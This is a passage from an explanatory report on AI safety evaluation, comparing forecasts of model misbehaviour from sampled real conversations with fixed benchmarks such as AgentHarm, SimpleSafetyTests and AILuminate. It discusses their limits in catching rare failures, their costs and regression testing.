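The method's main weakness is that it can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. If a kind of failure never appears in a million simulated conversations, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about three per million, which would still allow about 300 failures in 100 million conversations.

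The main study also left out business customers, coding agents, users who had opted out of data sharing, and conversations with attached files. Past conversations can't include uses that only the new model makes possible, or show how attackers will adapt to it.

Outsiders can't normally sample private conversations, so the researchers repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast from WildChat was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

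### What fixed benchmarks do better

A sample of real conversations changes whenever users change their habits, which makes it harder to compare models. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. With a fixed set of prompts, evaluators know that a different score didn't come from different questions. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists scale and this consistency across models as reasons to use automated evaluations.

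Fixed benchmarks also cost little to run. In 2024, testing GPT-4o on AgentHarm's public tasks took about ten minutes and cost $1 to $4, plus at most 50 cents for the judge. A developer can afford to rerun the test after every model change.

Rerunning the same benchmark on each new version of a model, which software engineers call regression testing, doesn't require strong assumptions about coverage. If one version refuses every prompt in SimpleSafetyTests and the next answers five of them, the developer knows something has gone wrong, even though the prompts cover only five areas of harm. It doesn't matter much that the benchmark is saturated, because the developer is looking for a fall from a perfect score.

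Replacing prompts to prevent tuning makes scores from different years harder to compare. MLCommons requires companies to state which version of AILuminate they used and to label results from retired versions as obsolete. Evaluators can still compare scores across years if they run the old and new prompts once on the same models, which shows how much of the change in scores comes from the prompts.

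Handwritten tests are also the more practical way to check for rare but severe failures, and Williams and colleagues recommend keeping them for this purpose. A random sample of a million conversations might not contain a request for help with a nerve agent, but an evaluator can write one in a minute.
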